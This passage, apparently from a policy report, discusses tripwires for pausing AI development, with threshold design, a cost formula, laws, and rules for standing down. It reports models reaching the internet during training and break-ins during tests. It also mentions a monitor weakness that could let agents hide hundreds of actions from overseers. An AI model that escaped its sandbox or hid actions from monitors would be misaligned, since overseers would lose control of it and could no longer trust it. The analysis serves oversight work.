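| August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra | A preset threshold that Astra might have reached |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning and holds its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in, and the same threshold |
| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests |
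| September | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| November | OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Cyber | A preset threshold |
| November | Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks | The company's own judgement |

Preset thresholds mostly led the companies to add safeguards or limit access, while the broader pauses in training followed events that weren't in any framework. This evidence covers only seven actions at two companies and relies on the reasons the companies gave. Still, an agency that had prepared only for crossings it had defined would have had no plan for the year's most disruptive events. An agency needs at least one trigger that doesn't name a capability, such as "any serious incident that the developer can't explain within 48 hours".

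An unforeseen event can also become a preset tripwire. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out new safeguards for each stage of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

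### The dispute over automatic triggers

OpenAI's internet rule works automatically because the signal is clear and stopping for an hour does little damage. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, are cautious about applying the same idea to government policy. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests designed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

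The first of these points is weaker than it looks. Nobody had attached a response to those milestones, so they were never tripwires. Passing a law exam is also harmless in itself, so a government may have been right to do nothing about it. OpenAI, by contrast, had attached a response to a threshold, and it acted in August, before it was sure that Astra had crossed that threshold.

The other two points are stronger. METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, so each side of a dispute about a 21-hour tripwire could have cited a result in its favor. Circumstances also matter. If a model with the same dangerous capability is already free to download, restricting a new one will achieve much less than the people who set the threshold expected.

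Supporters of automatic rules usually reply that discretion leads to delay. A company or minister who has to decide what to do when the tripwire is crossed will face all the drawbacks of acting, while the benefit remains uncertain. Someone can always ask for one more test. People can also move the threshold as AI approaches it, and they may do so in good faith, because a level of capability that once seemed alarming seems ordinary after a few months of use. An automatic rule makes it harder to delay or to move the threshold, though the people who wrote the rule can still repeal it, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

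Which is better depends on the action. Let q be the share of alarms that are false, A the harm of acting on a false alarm, and W the harm of waiting when the alarm is real. If officials who deliberate always reach the right answer but reach it late, an automatic response is better when

q · A < (1 − q) · W

or, rearranged, when q is less than W / (A + W). Suppose assembling the emergency team by mistake would waste £1 million, and assembling it late would cost £49 million. The agency should then assemble it automatically even if 97% of alarms are false, because the limit is 98%. If restricting the whole industry by mistake would cost £2 billion and restricting it late would cost £500 million, the limit is only 20%.

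These numbers are invented, but real ones would probably show the same contrast. The formula also understates the case for automatic action, because it leaves out the chance that officials will deliberate and wrongly decide to do nothing.

### Automatic review and discretionary action

Most proposals lie between these positions. Sarma and colleagues reject automatic responses but recommend setting triggers for reassessment in advance and tying them to things planners can observe. Crossing a tripwire would therefore oblige the government to review its plans and use that review to decide what to do.

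OpenAI made a similar suggestion in September for AI that improves itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes proposed international standards with shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI said the standards should not become a licensing system or a compulsory check before release. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

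Amodei would make more of the response automatic. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend this period. The wait would give reviewers time to examine the model before it influences the next one, without pressure to decide within days. With a four-month doubling time, 90 days is about three quarters of a doubling. But someone would still have to decide when a model is "much more capable", and a company could avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of a large one.

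An automatic review can easily become a formality in which officials note the crossing and ask for another report. Three rules would make this less likely. The review should have a deadline, and the agency should decide in advance what will happen if officials miss it. If they decide not to act, they should have to publish their reasons, including what evidence would change their minds. And someone who won't lose money or standing from a restriction should lead the review.

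For our agency, crossing a tripwire would automatically start the analyst's check, the recruitment of the emergency team and a review by the director, who would decide whether to spend the rest of the reserve. Ministers would decide about restrictions and would have to announce their decision within a month, even if it was to do nothing.

### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require developers to set thresholds, follow their own rules and report incidents. They leave the thresholds themselves largely to the companies:

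| | Duties concerning thresholds | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Define risk tiers, estimate when a model will pass the next one, proceed only if the risks are acceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California | Publish thresholds and planned safeguards, and follow them | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No |
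| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No |

The EU's AI Act contains a numerical tripwire. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole EU market or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets out how developers of such models can meet their binding duties under the Act.

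The code is unusually useful to planners because developers that sign it must estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or probabilities. These estimates go to the regulator and may never become public, so an agency in another country would gain a lot from an agreement to see them.

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for breaking it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. A company may change its thresholds, but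 must publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

So a Californian developer could still drop a pledge to pause, but it would have to do so publicly. The law also makes promises riskier to make. A company that promises to stop training at a certain level could be penalised for continuing, but almost never if it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures". Over time this may lead companies to write vaguer frameworks.

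New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The US Congress is considering two bills that go further on internal use. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. The second bill comes closest to a legal tripwire on the pace of AI progress, because the capability itself would trigger a report.

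### Thresholds for automated AI research

Fist and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, want governments to set thresholds for automated AI research before anyone has to slow down. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

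Besides low cost, they set three other conditions for any such measure. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid putting more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse. They favour acting early partly because they fear that without a prepared response, a political reaction to disruption from AI could lead to crude measures such as a general ban on new data centres.

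Moving resources is easier to defend than a complete stop, because the company keeps its staff and can still sell its products, but it is harder to verify. A project to make an AI system follow instructions more reliably may count as safety research, but it will also make the system a better researcher. An inspector would need access to the company's computing records and enough expertise to judge what each project is for.

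The threshold is also difficult to choose. Neither the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic nor METR's estimate of the speed-up there measures how much risk the automation creates. A threshold that requires both, such as more than half of research at AL4 and a threefold speed-up, would be less likely to trigger by mistake but could trigger too late.

Amodei would leave the choice of threshold to a qualified body such as CAISI, the US government's AI agency, which could then block the training or release of models that pass the threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he doesn't propose any values for it.

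InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's own proposal, made hours after Amodei published his essay. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability level. At the first level, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI left open who would enforce the requirement.

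OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Unlike time horizons, perplexity doesn't require evaluators to keep inventing longer tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Much of the progress since 2024 came from such reasoning, so a tripwire based on perplexity alone would probably have missed it. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because the company calculated them on internal code.

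### Standing down after a false alarm

The agency should also decide beforehand how a response ends. Otherwise an emergency team could stay on duty for years after a false alarm, or an impatient minister could disband it after one reassuring result.

If the agency uses the same threshold for raising and cancelling an alarm, measurement error will keep switching the alarm on and off. Suppose the true horizon is exactly 21 hours and measurements are typically half a doubling off. Each new reading then has a 50% chance of falling below a 21-hour tripwire. If the agency cancels the alarm only when a reading falls below 15 hours, the chance of cancelling it on any one reading drops to 17%. If it requires two such readings in a row, the chance is 3%.

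A false alarm about the level of AI is usually an early one. If the true horizon is 15 hours and it doubles every four months, it will reach 21 hours within two months. Disbanding a team that takes three months to assemble would be a mistake even though the alarm was false. The agency should stop the expensive work, keep whatever would take longer to rebuild than AI will take to reach the tripwire, and set a date for the next check. If a scoring mistake caused a false alarm about the pace of progress, however, the old scenario may still be right, and the agency can return to its former timetable.

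Who bears the burden of proof should depend on the measure. A government restriction on a whole industry should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless ministers renew it with new evidence. A developer that has lost control of a model should have to show that it has fixed the problem before restarting. Anthropic has adopted something like the second rule for its current delay, which it will extend if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. But Diario TI reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end the delay whenever it likes.

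OpenAI's 11-day pause is the best recent example of standing down, although the alarm was real. The company tested its defences, repaired what it found and told the public three weeks after restarting, but there was no outside check. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

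After a false alarm, officials will want to raise the threshold to prevent another, but they should wait until the next scheduled review and look at the whole record first. A rule that gives one false alarm every six or seven years may be working as the agency intended.
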